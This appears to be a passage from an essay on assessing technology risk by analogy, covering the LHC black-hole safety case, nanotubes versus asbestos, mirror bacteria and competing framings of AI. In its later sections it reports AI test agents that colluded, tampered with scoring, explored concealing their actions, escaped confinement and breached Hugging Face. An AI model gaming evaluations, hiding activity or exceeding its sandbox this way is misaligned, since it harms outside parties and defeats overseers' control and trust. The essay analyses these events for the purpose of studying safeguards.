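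Nobody appears to have assembled such a sample. *Pessimists Archive* collects warnings that failed, and histories of pollution and medicine collect warnings that people ignored. For a 2013 European Environment Agency report, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics of regulation had called false alarms, and agreed that only four were, including swine flu and the artificial sweetener saccharin. In many of the others, they found that the risk was real or still scientifically unsettled. This is evidence against the claim that regulators constantly panic over nothing. But their list came from other people's complaints, and because both men favour precaution, a less sympathetic reviewer might have accepted more.

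The FDA's record on medical devices comes closest to a perfect sample, because it starts from every device the agency allowed onto the market. But it covers one kind of product in one country, and it contains counts of recalls rather than comparisons of predictions with outcomes. Even a perfect sample would probably contain no global catastrophes. If there were none among 500 technologies, the rule of three would put the chance of catastrophe from the next one at no more than about 0.6%. That limit would hold only if the next technology could do nothing that the other 500 couldn't.

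## Comparisons that rest on a shared cause

When a role's record is too short or too different to settle a question about harm, the fifth step is to look outside the role for something that shares the cause of the harm. This comparison is called a cause-based analogy.

Pietsch, in *A causal approach to analogy*, starts from an idea close to Hesse's causal condition: a prediction carries over from one case to another if the differences between them are causally irrelevant to it. What counts as irrelevant depends on the context. The position of the stars at a person's birth normally makes no difference to their life, but it might if they are superstitious and a frightening horoscope changes how they behave. An assessor therefore can't dismiss a difference in general, and has to check it against a particular harm:

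1. Name one harm and write down the stages by which it would come about.
2. Find something that has already gone through those stages, preferably many times.
3. At each stage, ask whether any difference between the two cases could change what happens next.
4. If one could, find another case that covers that stage, or test it.

### Cosmic rays and the Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, collides protons at higher energies than any previous accelerator. Before it started up in 2008, some people feared that a collision might create a microscopic black hole, or some other exotic object, that would consume the Earth. Earlier accelerators had caused no such disaster, but they had never reached such energies, so their record couldn't show that the LHC was safe. Physicists looked instead at cosmic rays, fast particles from space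 that have been hitting the Earth since it formed.

The LHC's designers planned for two beams of 7 trillion electronvolts (7 TeV) to meet head-on, which makes all 14 TeV available for creating new particles. A cosmic ray strikes a proton that is standing still, so most of its energy goes into driving the debris forward. If the ray has energy E and the proton's mass is equivalent to an energy m, the useful energy is about:

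√(2 × E × m)

Since a proton's mass is 0.00094 TeV, a cosmic ray needs about 100,000 TeV to match the collision energy of the LHC. The most energetic cosmic rays on record have about a thousand times that much energy.

Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated how many such rays have hit the Earth. About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ strike each square centimetre every second, which gives about 3.5 × 10²² over the Earth's whole surface (5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres) and age (1.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds). The physicists expected each of the LHC's two largest detectors to record about 10¹⁷ collisions over its working life, so the Earth has already undergone the equivalent of roughly a hundred thousand LHC programmes. The Sun, with 10,000 times the surface area, has undergone the equivalent of about a billion. By the rule of three, the chance of disaster from one more programme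 would be below about 3 in a billion, provided that the collider's collisions and the cosmic rays' belong to the same process.

Cosmic-ray collisions differ from collider collisions in how fast their products move. A new particle made by a cosmic ray would keep most of the ray's forward motion. According to *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008), the heaviest black hole the LHC could make would have an energy of more than 100,000 TeV if a cosmic ray made it instead. At nearly the speed of light, it would cross the Earth in about 0.04 seconds. In the collider, the motions of the two beams cancel out, so the products tend to be slower, and a few might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold them. The Earth's survival therefore doesn't show what a black hole would do if it stayed inside the Earth.

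Whether this difference matters depends on the harm in question.

| Feared product | Does its speed matter? | What has survived the cosmic rays |
|---|---|---|
| A bubble of lower-energy vacuum, expanding through space | No, it would expand anyway | The visible universe |
| A magnetic monopole that destroys protons | No, its magnetic charge would stop it inside the Earth | The Earth |
| A stable black hole with an electric charge | No, the Earth or the Sun would stop it | The Earth and the Sun |
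| A stable black hole with no charge | Yes, it could pass straight through | White dwarfs and neutron stars |
| A strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself | Yes, a fast one might break up on impact | The Moon, and stars in general |

Physicists expect any microscopic black hole to evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation. No experiment has yet been sensitive enough to detect this radiation directly, so Giddings and Mangano supposed that it doesn't happen. Even then, most of these black holes would start out charged, because charged quarks would produce them. A dangerous one would have to lose its charge without evaporating, although both processes rely on much the same quantum principles. Ord and colleagues describe the safety case as a series of bounds, each of which applies if the one before it fails. Shared assumptions usually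 weaken a set of arguments, but here the shared principles help, because the danger arises only if one process fails and the other works.

Giddings and Mangano then granted this odd case too, and looked for something dense enough to stop a fast, uncharged black hole. A white dwarf, the remnant of a star like the Sun, packs roughly the Sun's mass into a ball the size of the Earth. They made two calculations, one assuming the fastest possible growth inside the Earth and the other assuming the slowest possible growth inside a dense star. The results depend on the size of hypothetical extra dimensions of space, without which the LHC couldn't make black holes. In theories with these dimensions, gravity is unusually strong at distances shorter than a *crossover radius* and normal beyond it.

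- If the crossover radius is below about 200 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), a black hole trapped in the Earth would grow too slowly to matter within the natural lifetime of the solar system.
- If it is above about 15 ångströms, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers know to be a billion years old or more.

Every possible radius meets at least one of these conditions, and a radius between 15 and 200 ångströms meets both. If the two numbers had been reversed, a black hole with a radius between them could have consumed the Earth even though cosmic rays had left no sign of the danger in the stars.

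The repaired argument also relies on assumptions. Neutron stars are far denser than white dwarfs, but their magnetic fields can slow an incoming cosmic ray until its collision is weaker than the LHC's. Many white dwarfs are unsuitable for similar reasons, or because they might not trap a black hole. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) points out that the argument came to depend mainly on eight observed white dwarfs with the right mass, magnetic field and age. Astronomers have to be right about those stars and roughly right about the composition of cosmic rays. The composition matters because a heavy nucleus divides its energy among many protons and neutrons, so each hits with less. Giddings and Mangano allowed for this by assuming that most of the rays are heavy nuclei, despite growing evidence that they aren't.

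The argument about strangelets had to be fixed in a different way. An older version relied on the Moon, where iron nuclei in cosmic rays strike iron nuclei in the surface directly because there is no atmosphere. Its proponents had to assume that iron collisions resemble collisions of gold or lead, and guess how fast any strangelets would be moving. Later experiments with copper nuclei at an American collider supported both assumptions. Another argument doesn't depend on speed. It holds that strangelets made by collisions in interstellar space would have ended up inside new stars and blown them up. This works only if strangelets last long enough for a star to form around them.

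Ellis and colleagues concluded that black holes from the LHC "present no conceivable danger", which is uncomfortably close to what Lovelock wrote about CFCs. Four of the five authors worked at CERN, and one of them, Mangano, also co-wrote the white dwarf paper. The case is still much better than Lovelock's, because these physicists followed the feared process stage by stage and replaced the comparison where it failed. Using other stars also avoids much of the worry about survivorship bias, because we could have seen a shortage of old white dwarfs but not the end of the Earth. The LHC's operation since 2010 adds little evidence of safety, because a trapped black hole might take far longer than that to grow.

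### Carbon nanotubes and asbestos

A carbon nanotube is a sheet of carbon atoms rolled into a tube, or several such tubes nested one inside another. Nanotubes are light and extremely strong, and they conduct heat and electricity well. The world market for them grew from about $51 million in 2006 to $4.47 billion in 2018, according to *Do Carbon Nanotubes and Asbestos Fibers Exhibit Common Toxicity Mechanisms?*.

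Toxicologists compared nanotubes to asbestos because some nanotubes are shaped like asbestos fibres and are about as hard for the body to break down. Someone judging nanotubes by their role in batteries would have compared them to carbon black, a fine soot that manufacturers had already used to help the electrodes conduct. A fibre can be thin enough to travel deep into the lungs but too long for a macrophage, a cell that clears away debris, to swallow. The macrophage then keeps releasing chemicals that inflame the tissue around it, and the inflammation can continue for years if the fibre also resists dissolving. Asbestos causes lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, usually decades after a person breathes it in.

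In 2008 Craig Poland and colleagues tested whether nanotubes are harmful because of their length. They injected 50 micrograms of material into the abdomens of mice, where the lining is similar to that of the chest, and examined the mice after a day or a week. Some mice received long nanotubes and others received short or tangled ones. Comparison groups received long asbestos fibres, short fibres of the same kind of asbestos, carbon black, or the liquid without any particles. The long nanotubes and the long asbestos caused inflammation and *granulomas*, clumps of immune cells that form around material the body can't remove. The short asbestos, the tangled nanotubes and the carbon black did little. The review *Macrophage Recognition of Crystals and Nanoparticles* calls the experiment seminal.

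The controls make this a good test of the comparison. Carbon black would also have inflamed the tissue if carbon itself were the problem, and long carbon tubes should have done nothing if asbestos were harmful only because of its chemistry. But a week is too short for cancer to develop, and the nanotubes were injected, whereas people inhale them if they are exposed at all.

Later studies covered some of this ground. Also in 2008, Japanese researchers reported mesothelioma in mice injected with a product called MWCNT-7, although they used a very large dose and mice bred to develop tumours easily. In 2014 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified MWCNT-7 as possibly carcinogenic to humans. It found too little evidence to classify any other nanotube, which is different from finding them safe. In a two-year study published in 2016, rats that inhaled MWCNT-7 developed lung cancer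 but no mesothelioma. Chernova, Murphy and colleagues (2017), in *Long-Fiber Carbon Nanotubes Replicate Asbestos-Induced Mesothelioma*, did find mesothelioma in mice after placing long nanotubes in the chest cavity, and found that the tubes had disrupted the same tumour-suppressing gene as asbestos. (Poland was one of the co-authors, so this is not an entirely separate confirmation.)

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Nanotubes*, still single out MWCNT-7 when describing the animal evidence. The comparison with asbestos therefore fits long, stiff, durable tubes and probably doesn't fit short or tangled ones. It applies even less to most other nanomaterials, such as the roughly round particles in some foods. European Union rules adopted in 2024 likewise use length and thickness to determine which multi-walled tubes are classified as carcinogens. Nobody has yet tied a human cancer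 to nanotubes, but that isn't reassuring, because such cancers would take decades to appear and few workers have handled nanotubes for that long.

### Predicting from similar molecules

Toxicologists routinely make comparisons of this kind. If nobody has tested a chemical, they may predict its effects from test results for similar molecules, a method called *read-across*. They expect similar molecules to take part in similar processes in the body.

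In 2018 Thomas Luechtefeld and colleagues automated read-across with a large database of registered chemicals and checked its predictions for nine hazards, including skin irritation and damage to genes. The version closest to the traditional method had a *balanced accuracy* of 70 to 80%. This is the average of its success rates for harmful and harmless chemicals, and guessing would score 50%. A version that also used everything else in the database reached 80 to 95%. Animal tests themselves gave the same result when repeated in 78 to 96% of cases. Other toxicologists criticised the data and methods, so the true figures may be lower.

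Suppose that 100 of 1,000 untested chemicals are harmful, and that read-across correctly classifies 75% of the harmful ones and 75% of the harmless ones. It would clear 675 harmless chemicals and 25 harmful ones. A cleared chemical would therefore have a 3.6% chance of being harmful (25 out of 700), down from 10% before screening. That is useful for deciding what to test first, but it is a poor reason to skip testing a chemical that millions of people will swallow.

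Some of the mistakes involve molecules that look almost the same. Hexane, a solvent in glues and degreasers, is a chain of six carbon atoms. The body turns it into a compound with two oxygen atoms, whose spacing lets it damage proteins in nerve fibres, and workers who breathed a lot of hexane have lost feeling and strength in their hands and feet. Pentane, with five carbon atoms, and heptane, with seven, produce little or none of this type of compound and aren't known to cause the disease at ordinary workplace exposures. Comparing the three by their role as solvents or by their overall structure would miss this difference, but a toxicologist who knows about the spacing of the oxygen atoms can predict it.

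The most similar pairs of molecules are mirror images, which have the same atoms and bonds and differ only as a left hand differs from a right. One form of penicillamine treats Wilson's disease, in which copper builds up in the body, but its mirror image is poisonous.

### Bacteria built the other way round

Proteins in living things consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, and the sugars in DNA are right-handed. A mirror bacterium would have both reversed. Nobody has made one, but in 2019, at a meeting about ideas for the US National Science Foundation to fund, some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists proposed trying to make one. They hoped the bacteria could manufacture mirror-image drugs, which last longer in the body because enzymes can't easily break them down.

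In that role, a mirror bacterium is one more engineered microbe, and engineered microbes have had a good safety record since Asilomar. But all of them were built from ordinary molecules, so whatever normally keeps bacteria in check could still act on them. To judge mirror bacteria by cause, we have to ask which of those checks depend on handedness. John Glass, a biologist who attended the meeting, recalls in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) that no immunologist or specialist in infectious disease was there.

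| What limits ordinary bacteria | Why it might fail against mirror bacteria | What remains in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Immune systems | Many of the receptors that detect microbes fit only one hand | Some sugars on cells occur in both forms, and immune systems recognise both |
| Viruses that infect bacteria | They would not recognise mirror molecules | Very little |
| Predators such as amoebae | They might not recognise or digest mirror cells | How predators would behave in real soil or water |
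| Food | Some nutrients have no handedness, so mirror bacteria could use them | Whether they could compete with ordinary bacteria on so restricted a diet |

In December 2024, 38 researchers from ten countries warned in *Science*, alongside a 299-page technical report, that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants and spread through ecosystems with little to stop them. They thought the ability to make one was "at least a decade away". They said nobody should do research aimed at creating mirror life unless evidence emerges that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Some of the researchers had been working towards mirror cells themselves. One of them, Kate Adamala, told Scientific American (*Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*) that the practical uses that had attracted them were "the reasons we’re terrified of it now". As with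 CFCs, the advantage and the danger come from the same property.

Researchers are more confident in some parts of the argument than in others. In Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025), Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate who helped lead the group, calls the resistance to viruses "absolutely 100 percent sure". He also expects mirror bacteria to escape immune systems completely or almost completely, but this is a prediction about an organism that doesn't exist. The immunologist Timothy Hand was unworried at first, because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind after considering the earlier stages of an immune response, when cells have to detect an invader before the body makes antibodies in quantity. The receptors these cells use are themselves one-handed.

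The best-known sceptic is Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, who expects mirror bacteria to be at a "gross competitive disadvantage" and compares the warning to banning the transistor because it might lead to cybercrime thirty years later. His first objection concerns cause, and even The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* concedes that such an organism would start with a disadvantage in feeding itself. The group replies that enough usable food exists, and that a slow-growing organism may still spread if hardly anything kills it. The transistor comparison is a weaker objection, because people could respond to the first cybercrimes and correct their mistakes. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image molecules at Westlake University in China, objects that mirror organisms are far beyond present science, and that restrictions could hold back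 useful medicines.

Most developments since then have concerned policy. Several funders have refused to support work towards mirror organisms, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board said that international guardrails should be in place well before mirror life becomes possible. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, advise the American government to start now on slow measures such as treaties and legislation. Progress on non-mirror artificial cells has also made some people doubt that mirror life is still a decade away. Internazionale's *Meglio non passare attraverso lo specchio* (2026), which covers a meeting of biologists in Singapore, cites a cell announced in July that could feed, grow and replicate.

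The scientific evidence has advanced more slowly. *Mirror Image Biology* (National Academies, 2026) summarises a two-day workshop from the previous September, which didn't try to reach a consensus. Participants' views on the threat varied, and one said that significant evidence for assessing it was lacking. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that computer simulations suggest few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria, but that the claim about immune systems is less certain. Researchers could test part of that claim by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules, without building a mirror organism or making one easier to build.

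The warning about mirror bacteria is untested, and the most direct test would be too dangerous to run. The comparison between nanotubes and asbestos was also untested before 2008, but nanotubes already existed and a mistake would have harmed only the mice. The case for caution about mirror bacteria is good even for someone who thinks the warning is probably wrong. By the formula for flawed arguments, a small chance that the warning is right still leaves a large risk, and chemists can keep making mirror-image drugs without mirror bacteria. The case would be stronger if independent laboratories had tried to refute the immune argument. The people who examined that argument before publication looked for mistakes, but most had joined a group that was already worried.

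### Unknown causes and missing harms

A comparison by cause is possible only if somebody knows the cause or can make a reasonable guess at it. Nobody in 1930 could have made such a comparison for Freon and the ozone layer. But the knowledge can be incomplete. Jaurand, Renier and Daubriac (2009), in *Mesothelioma*, acknowledged that scientists did not fully understand how asbestos causes disease, but thought they knew enough to propose which features of the fibres were responsible. That was enough to design experiments on nanotubes, though it would not have been enough to declare a nanotube safe because it lacked those features.

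The other difficulty is that each comparison covers one process, and a technology can do harm through several. Some nanotubes contain traces of the metals used to grow them, such as nickel, and comparing the tubes with asbestos fibres gives no reason to check for metal poisoning. Finding a convincing match for one harm, like finding a familiar role, may lead an assessor to feel that the whole technology has been dealt with.

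The cosmic-ray argument covers only what the collisions produce. On 19 September 2008, nine days after the LHC first circulated its beams, an electrical connection between two magnets failed, and several tonnes of helium escaped into the tunnel. Nobody was hurt, but dozens of magnets were damaged or needed cleaning, and the collider didn't run again for more than a year. White dwarfs provide no evidence about this kind of accident, but engineers trying to anticipate it could have learned a good deal from earlier accelerators with superconducting magnets.

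## Testing the roles proposed for AI

People disagree more about the role of AI than they did about the role of refrigerants or sedatives, partly because companies sell the same AI system for many jobs. *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (Maas, 2023) lists 55 comparisons and sorts them into five themes: what AI is (a brain, an alien), how it works (an agent, an autocomplete), how people relate to it (a tool, an animal), what they use it for (an adviser, a weapon), and what side effects it has (pollution, global catastrophe).

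Only about a quarter of the catalogue's entries concern what people use AI for, so most aren't roles in the strict sense. But a name can still lead people to apply a role's rules. For example, a regulator who calls an AI system a "product" will tend to apply product-safety law. Maas warns that this law doesn't address risks that arise while a company is still developing the system. He also holds that a metaphor can't be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. That may be true of metaphors that help people talk, but the claim that AI carries the same risks as an employee or a bomb can be false.

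In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like". They recruited 12,933 people between May 2023 and August 2024 and kept 11,790 valid metaphors after discarding answers that ChatGPT might have written. Software grouped the answers by meaning, and the researchers merged the groups into 20 dominant metaphors, including tool, brain, thief and god. To measure how human-like an answer made AI sound, they used a language model to compare the probability of "he" or "she" with that of "it" as the subject of a sentence. "He is a teacher" is much more likely than "It is a teacher", so calling AI a teacher counts as treating it like a person.

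On this measure, AI's human-likeness rose by 34% over the period, and its perceived warmth by 41%. The metaphors and the perceptions behind them accounted for about 21% of the variation in people's trust in AI and 18% in their willingness to use it. People who called AI a thief trusted it less. These are correlations, so people may have chosen metaphors to suit the trust they already had. The survey also ended before most people had experience of AI that acts on its own, and that experience has since become the main test of every role proposed for AI.

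### The break-in at Hugging Face

An *AI agent* is a program that uses an AI model to take a series of actions, such as browsing the web, writing code and operating other software, towards a goal with little supervision. In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools.

The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* (2026) summarises outside investigators' findings about AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills. OpenAI expected each agent to work alone in a closed environment. Some of the tasks were effectively impossible to complete as intended. The agents found a way to communicate, shared discoveries and divided up the work. Some tried to interfere with the scoring, and others explored ways to alter or conceal what they had done. Many got onto the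 internet and reached Hugging Face while looking for help with the tasks or a way around the test.

METR, one of two research groups that reviewed the incident, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the scoring worked. Hugging Face had reported the break-in to the FBI without knowing who or what was responsible, according to *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026).

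Other incidents occurred that summer. Anthropic, a rival company, disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, and in September OpenAI disclosed six more cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour.

In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, Higgins (2026) thinks observers panicked because they accepted the industry's account of how powerful its agents are. In his view, OpenAI had failed to restrict the agents, and they followed a logical path to an outside server without hacking or cheating. He is probably right that better restrictions would have stopped them. But poor restrictions don't explain why some agents tried to interfere with their scores or hide their activity. An assessor needs a role that covers both the poor restrictions and this behavior.

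### AI as ordinary technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for treating AI as an ordinary technology in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They see AI as a tool that people can and should stay in control of, and they argue that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They contrast this view with treating AI as "akin to a separate species". They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a technology can be normal in their sense and still change a great deal. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they restate their thesis as a weak claim, that society should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies.

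Their main evidence is that powerful technologies take a long time to spread. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it took up only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. If AI made those hours 25% more productive, it raised overall productivity by 0.125 to 0.875%. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan says that so much has to go right before a more capable model changes the economy that the change will take decades.

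This role comes with the safeguards that societies already apply to machines and software. Makers are liable for faults, each industry has its own regulator, and security specialists have standard ways of limiting what a program can access. Slow adoption is a safeguard too. If hospitals and banks take years to adopt a system, its faults should appear while relatively few people depend on it.

Several critics object to the word "normal". Yascha Mounk, who interviewed Narayanan for Persuasion, said that change on the scale of electricity still seems "pretty abnormal". *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* raises a similar objection about systems with near-human abilities. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk on AI in education, treats the label as a rhetorical move. These objections are fair, but they hardly affect the argument about risk, which depends on whether the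 usual safeguards will work.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) challenges the argument itself, claiming that slow adoption is evidence about institutions and only very weak evidence about the technology they are adopting. It also disputes the comparison with earlier technologies, arguing that they gave people better tools to act on the world with their minds, whereas AI does some of the thinking.

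The critique draws a parallel with chess, where experts kept expecting human judgement to remain superior. In 1996 David Levy, a chess master who had won a bet against computers in 1978, predicted that Garry Kasparov would beat IBM's Deep Blue by six games to nil. Kasparov won by four points to two and lost the rematch a year later. He then argued for years that a person and a computer together would beat the best computer alone, but by about 2013 the person no longer improved the computer's play.

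Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that machines far outperform people at chess, where speed matters. But they thought people were already close to the best possible performance in many other areas, because the outcomes are inherently unpredictable. According to the critique, their predictions about forecasting and persuasion had already failed or soon would.

The evidence on work is mixed. According to the critique, AI has written about 90% of Claude Code, a programming tool that Anthropic sells. But Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* lists a June 2026 essay in which they argue that AI hasn't replaced software engineers and won't. Both claims could be true, because someone still has to decide what to build and check that it works. *At a glance* also lists an August essay that uses two case studies to argue that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

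Narayanan and Kapoor gave their fullest reply to critics in September 2026, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They admitted three mistakes. They had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test AI, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are, and so underestimated how fast it could improve in areas such as cybersecurity.

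But Narayanan and Kapoor think the incidents support their main claim, that AI will develop continuously enough for people to respond. People discovered what the agents were doing while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks, and the public reacted fiercely. Narayanan and Kapoor want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They also want more investment in *control* (restrictions and monitoring outside the model), which they expect to achieve more than further work on *alignment* (changing the model itself so that it is less likely to do harm). They say known control methods would have prevented the break-in, though more capable agents will need better ones.

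This is a serious reply, and the liability proposal seems right whichever role one prefers. But the first two admissions weaken the role more than Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. Slow adoption can protect people only from systems that have to be adopted before they can do harm, and these agents attacked another company during a test, before OpenAI had sold them to anyone for that kind of work. The other safeguards depend on careful organisations, and one of the world's leading AI companies hadn't taken precautions that security specialists consider basic. Relying on agents being bad at hiding is also risky, because the next model could be better at it.

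### AI as an employee

Companies increasingly use AI agents the way they use junior staff. They give an agent instructions in ordinary language, let it use the company's accounts and software, and expect it to fill in the details sensibly. The comparison is useful because, as The Roots of Progress' *Four lenses on AI risks* explains, anyone who acts on another person's behalf may pursue their own interests, or follow the letter of an instruction while defeating its purpose. An employee may chase a bonus at the company's expense, and some people who are trained to obey rules learn only to avoid getting caught.

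The essay was written before autonomous agents were widely used, and its warning fits the events of 2026 well. It also fits what people do when they can't meet a target honestly. In 2016 the American bank Wells Fargo said it had dismissed about 5,300 employees over five years for opening accounts that customers hadn't asked for, mostly under pressure from sales targets. A manager who knew this would have expected trouble from giving agents impossible tasks and scoring them on the results.

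The safety tests for a role are the usual controls on staff, such as references, probation, supervision, limits on authority, audits and the threat of dismissal or prosecution. The Roots of Progress recommends giving AI no more power than a person would get and at least as much scrutiny. That is a sensible minimum, but these controls work on staff partly because of facts about people that nobody needed to write down.

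| Workplace safeguard | What it assumes about the worker | What may differ for copies of an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Two people must approve a payment | They are separate individuals with different weaknesses | Copies share their training, so whatever fools one may fool the other |
| A supervisor checks the work every week | Only so much can go wrong in a week | Hundreds of agents can work day and night, each faster than a person |
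| Dismissal, prosecution or disgrace | The worker has a job, liberty and reputation to lose | It is unclear what, if anything, an agent has to lose |
| References and probation | The person's past behaviour predicts their future behaviour | A new version has no record, and may act differently when it detects a test |

Suppose 1 clerk in 100 would approve a certain forged invoice. Two clerks who judge independently would both approve it 1 time in 10,000. If the company replaces them with two copies of one model, the chance that both approve it could be close to 1 in 100, because the same flaw may mislead both copies. Copies don't always act alike, since they receive different messages and different work. By METR's count, about 500 of the 1,200 agents never joined the attack. But about 700 did, and an employer with 1,200 human staff would hardly plan for that many of them joining a burglary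 within days.

Speed explains less of what went wrong than one might expect. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* quotes Dean Ball, an OpenAI vice-president, as saying that the agents had operated "undetected for weeks". A human supervisor reading the messages once a week would have had time to notice, so OpenAI seems to have supervised its agents less than many firms supervise their interns.

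An AI model's lack of a work history is harder to fix. An employer learns about a new worker from references and a trial period, and the nearest equivalent for an AI model is an evaluation. The agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, partly to find out how it scored them, so they were targeting the test that should have shown how far to trust them.

Threats of punishment can still influence the company. The US Senate, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries into the incident. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warn that investigators who focus on the behaviour of "rogue" agents, rather than on how managers designed and ran the test, may end up making OpenAI's defence for it. Treating agents as employees could increase this danger. An employer is generally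 liable for what staff do as part of their jobs, but can often avoid liability for a worker who acted for their own purposes. A company shouldn't be able to use that defence for software it trained and ran.

The employee comparison can also make AI look harder to control than it is. A company can record everything an agent does, run the same situation a thousand times to see how it behaves, and stop every copy at once. No employee would accept these measures and workplace rules don't require them, so an assessor who applied only those rules would miss some of the best safeguards available.

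Some writers object to any comparison with humans. Mint's *Thinking of AI agents as digital humans is convenient* (2026) criticises the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel for describing the agents as "civilisations" that rose and fell. According to the article, the agents were neither ambitious nor loyal, and their lack of hesitation surprised people only because people had been thinking of them as human. This warning is useful because much workplace security relies on most staff having a conscience. But the article's own explanation, that the agents were making the most of a computing budget, is also a claim about what drove them, and it needs evidence as much as Patel's does.

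*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) proposes "agentic tool" as a middle term. An agentic tool can pursue goals with some autonomy, but people set its objectives and limits, and the term doesn't imply human motives or moral responsibility. The paper argues that how AI is described affects which roles society lets it fill. "Agentic tool" describes the agents of 2026 better than "tool" or "employee" does, but nothing has filled this role before, so it has no established safety tests.

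### AI as a strategic weapon

Comparisons of AI with nuclear weapons are mostly about governments, whereas autonomous weapons raise narrower questions about particular machines. If advanced AI gave one country a decisive military advantage, its rivals would race to catch up, and each side would have a reason to neglect safety. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works on possible lessons from nuclear history.

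The role's safety tests are inspections, controls on materials, treaties and deterrence. Several proposals in Hatz's review adapt these directly. Some treat advanced computer chips like uranium, as a scarce ingredient that governments can track and withhold. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that rival powers could deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it, an arrangement they call "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction".

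The physical differences matter for each of these safeguards. Inspectors can weigh uranium and notice when a bomb is missing from a stockpile. A trained AI model is a file, so someone can copy it and leave the original in place. Chips are easier to count than files, but most of them are used for ordinary work. Deterrence also requires a country to know who attacked it, but Hugging Face didn't know who had attacked it until OpenAI came forward.

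Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ. It gives scholars concepts for describing rivalry, shows which policies have failed and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed dangerous nuclear activities under international control. In one scholar's view, the Soviet Union rejected it because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. A country that leads in AI could learn that rivals are unlikely to accept a treaty that locks in its lead. This lesson concerns how governments treat their rivals, so it doesn't depend on AI resembling a bomb.

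None of these uses is evidence that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons. A diplomat can learn from the Baruch Plan without taking a view on that. The comparison also does little to explain agents that exceed their instructions. A nuclear weapon can go off by accident or on a mistaken order, but it doesn't try to bypass its safeguards. If a government had only secured its AI against foreign spies, it would have had no protection against what happened at OpenAI.

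### AI as a separate species or culture

The most alarming of these comparisons likens AI to a more capable people or species. The Roots of Progress describes how expanding Western empires came to dominate even relatively advanced China, and how humans spread across the Earth and dominated other animals. Much of the harm to animals was accidental, as when people cleared forests for farmland and wiped out whatever lived there. If AI became far more capable than people, it might harm them in the same way, with or without hostility.

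A species or an empire isn't a role in the usual sense, because nobody employs one to do a job, and almost no safety tests exist for either. The nearest are quarantine rules, which keep a foreign plant or animal out until somebody shows it is safe. People who take the comparison seriously tend to want similar rules for advanced AI.

The newcomers prevailed because they were more capable in ways that mattered, had aims of their own, and could support themselves. AI already outperforms people at some tasks, though very unevenly. The agents at OpenAI kept working towards a goal that nobody had approved in that form, but the goal seems to have grown out of the test they were taking, and there is no sign that it outlasted the test. They were not self-sufficient, since they ran on OpenAI's computers and stopped when OpenAI stopped them. So at most two of the three conditions were partly met in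 2026.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that intelligence can't be measured on a single scale running from mice through people to machines. They argue that power is what matters, and that people who use AI will have more of it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that a person is clearly smarter than a mouse, however many dimensions intelligence has, and that powerful people benefit from intelligence by hiring physicists. Both sides therefore accept that the danger depends on how much power AI systems gain. An assessor can monitor that power by recording what people allow these systems to control, without first defining intelligence.

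### Chimpanzees and golden retrievers

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, argued in 2024 that alarming comparisons deserve as much suspicion as reassuring ones. People worried about AI had compared it to aliens, octopuses, engineered viruses and a baby chimpanzee that might grow up to tear its owner's face off. Barnett asked why they chose a chimpanzee instead of a golden retriever, and suspected they did so for effect. He accepted that a chimpanzee can illustrate how a carefully raised creature might turn dangerous. But he objected to treating the illustration as a reason to think AI will do the same, since it includes no tested account of how AI works. He wanted detailed arguments about AI to replace most analogies.

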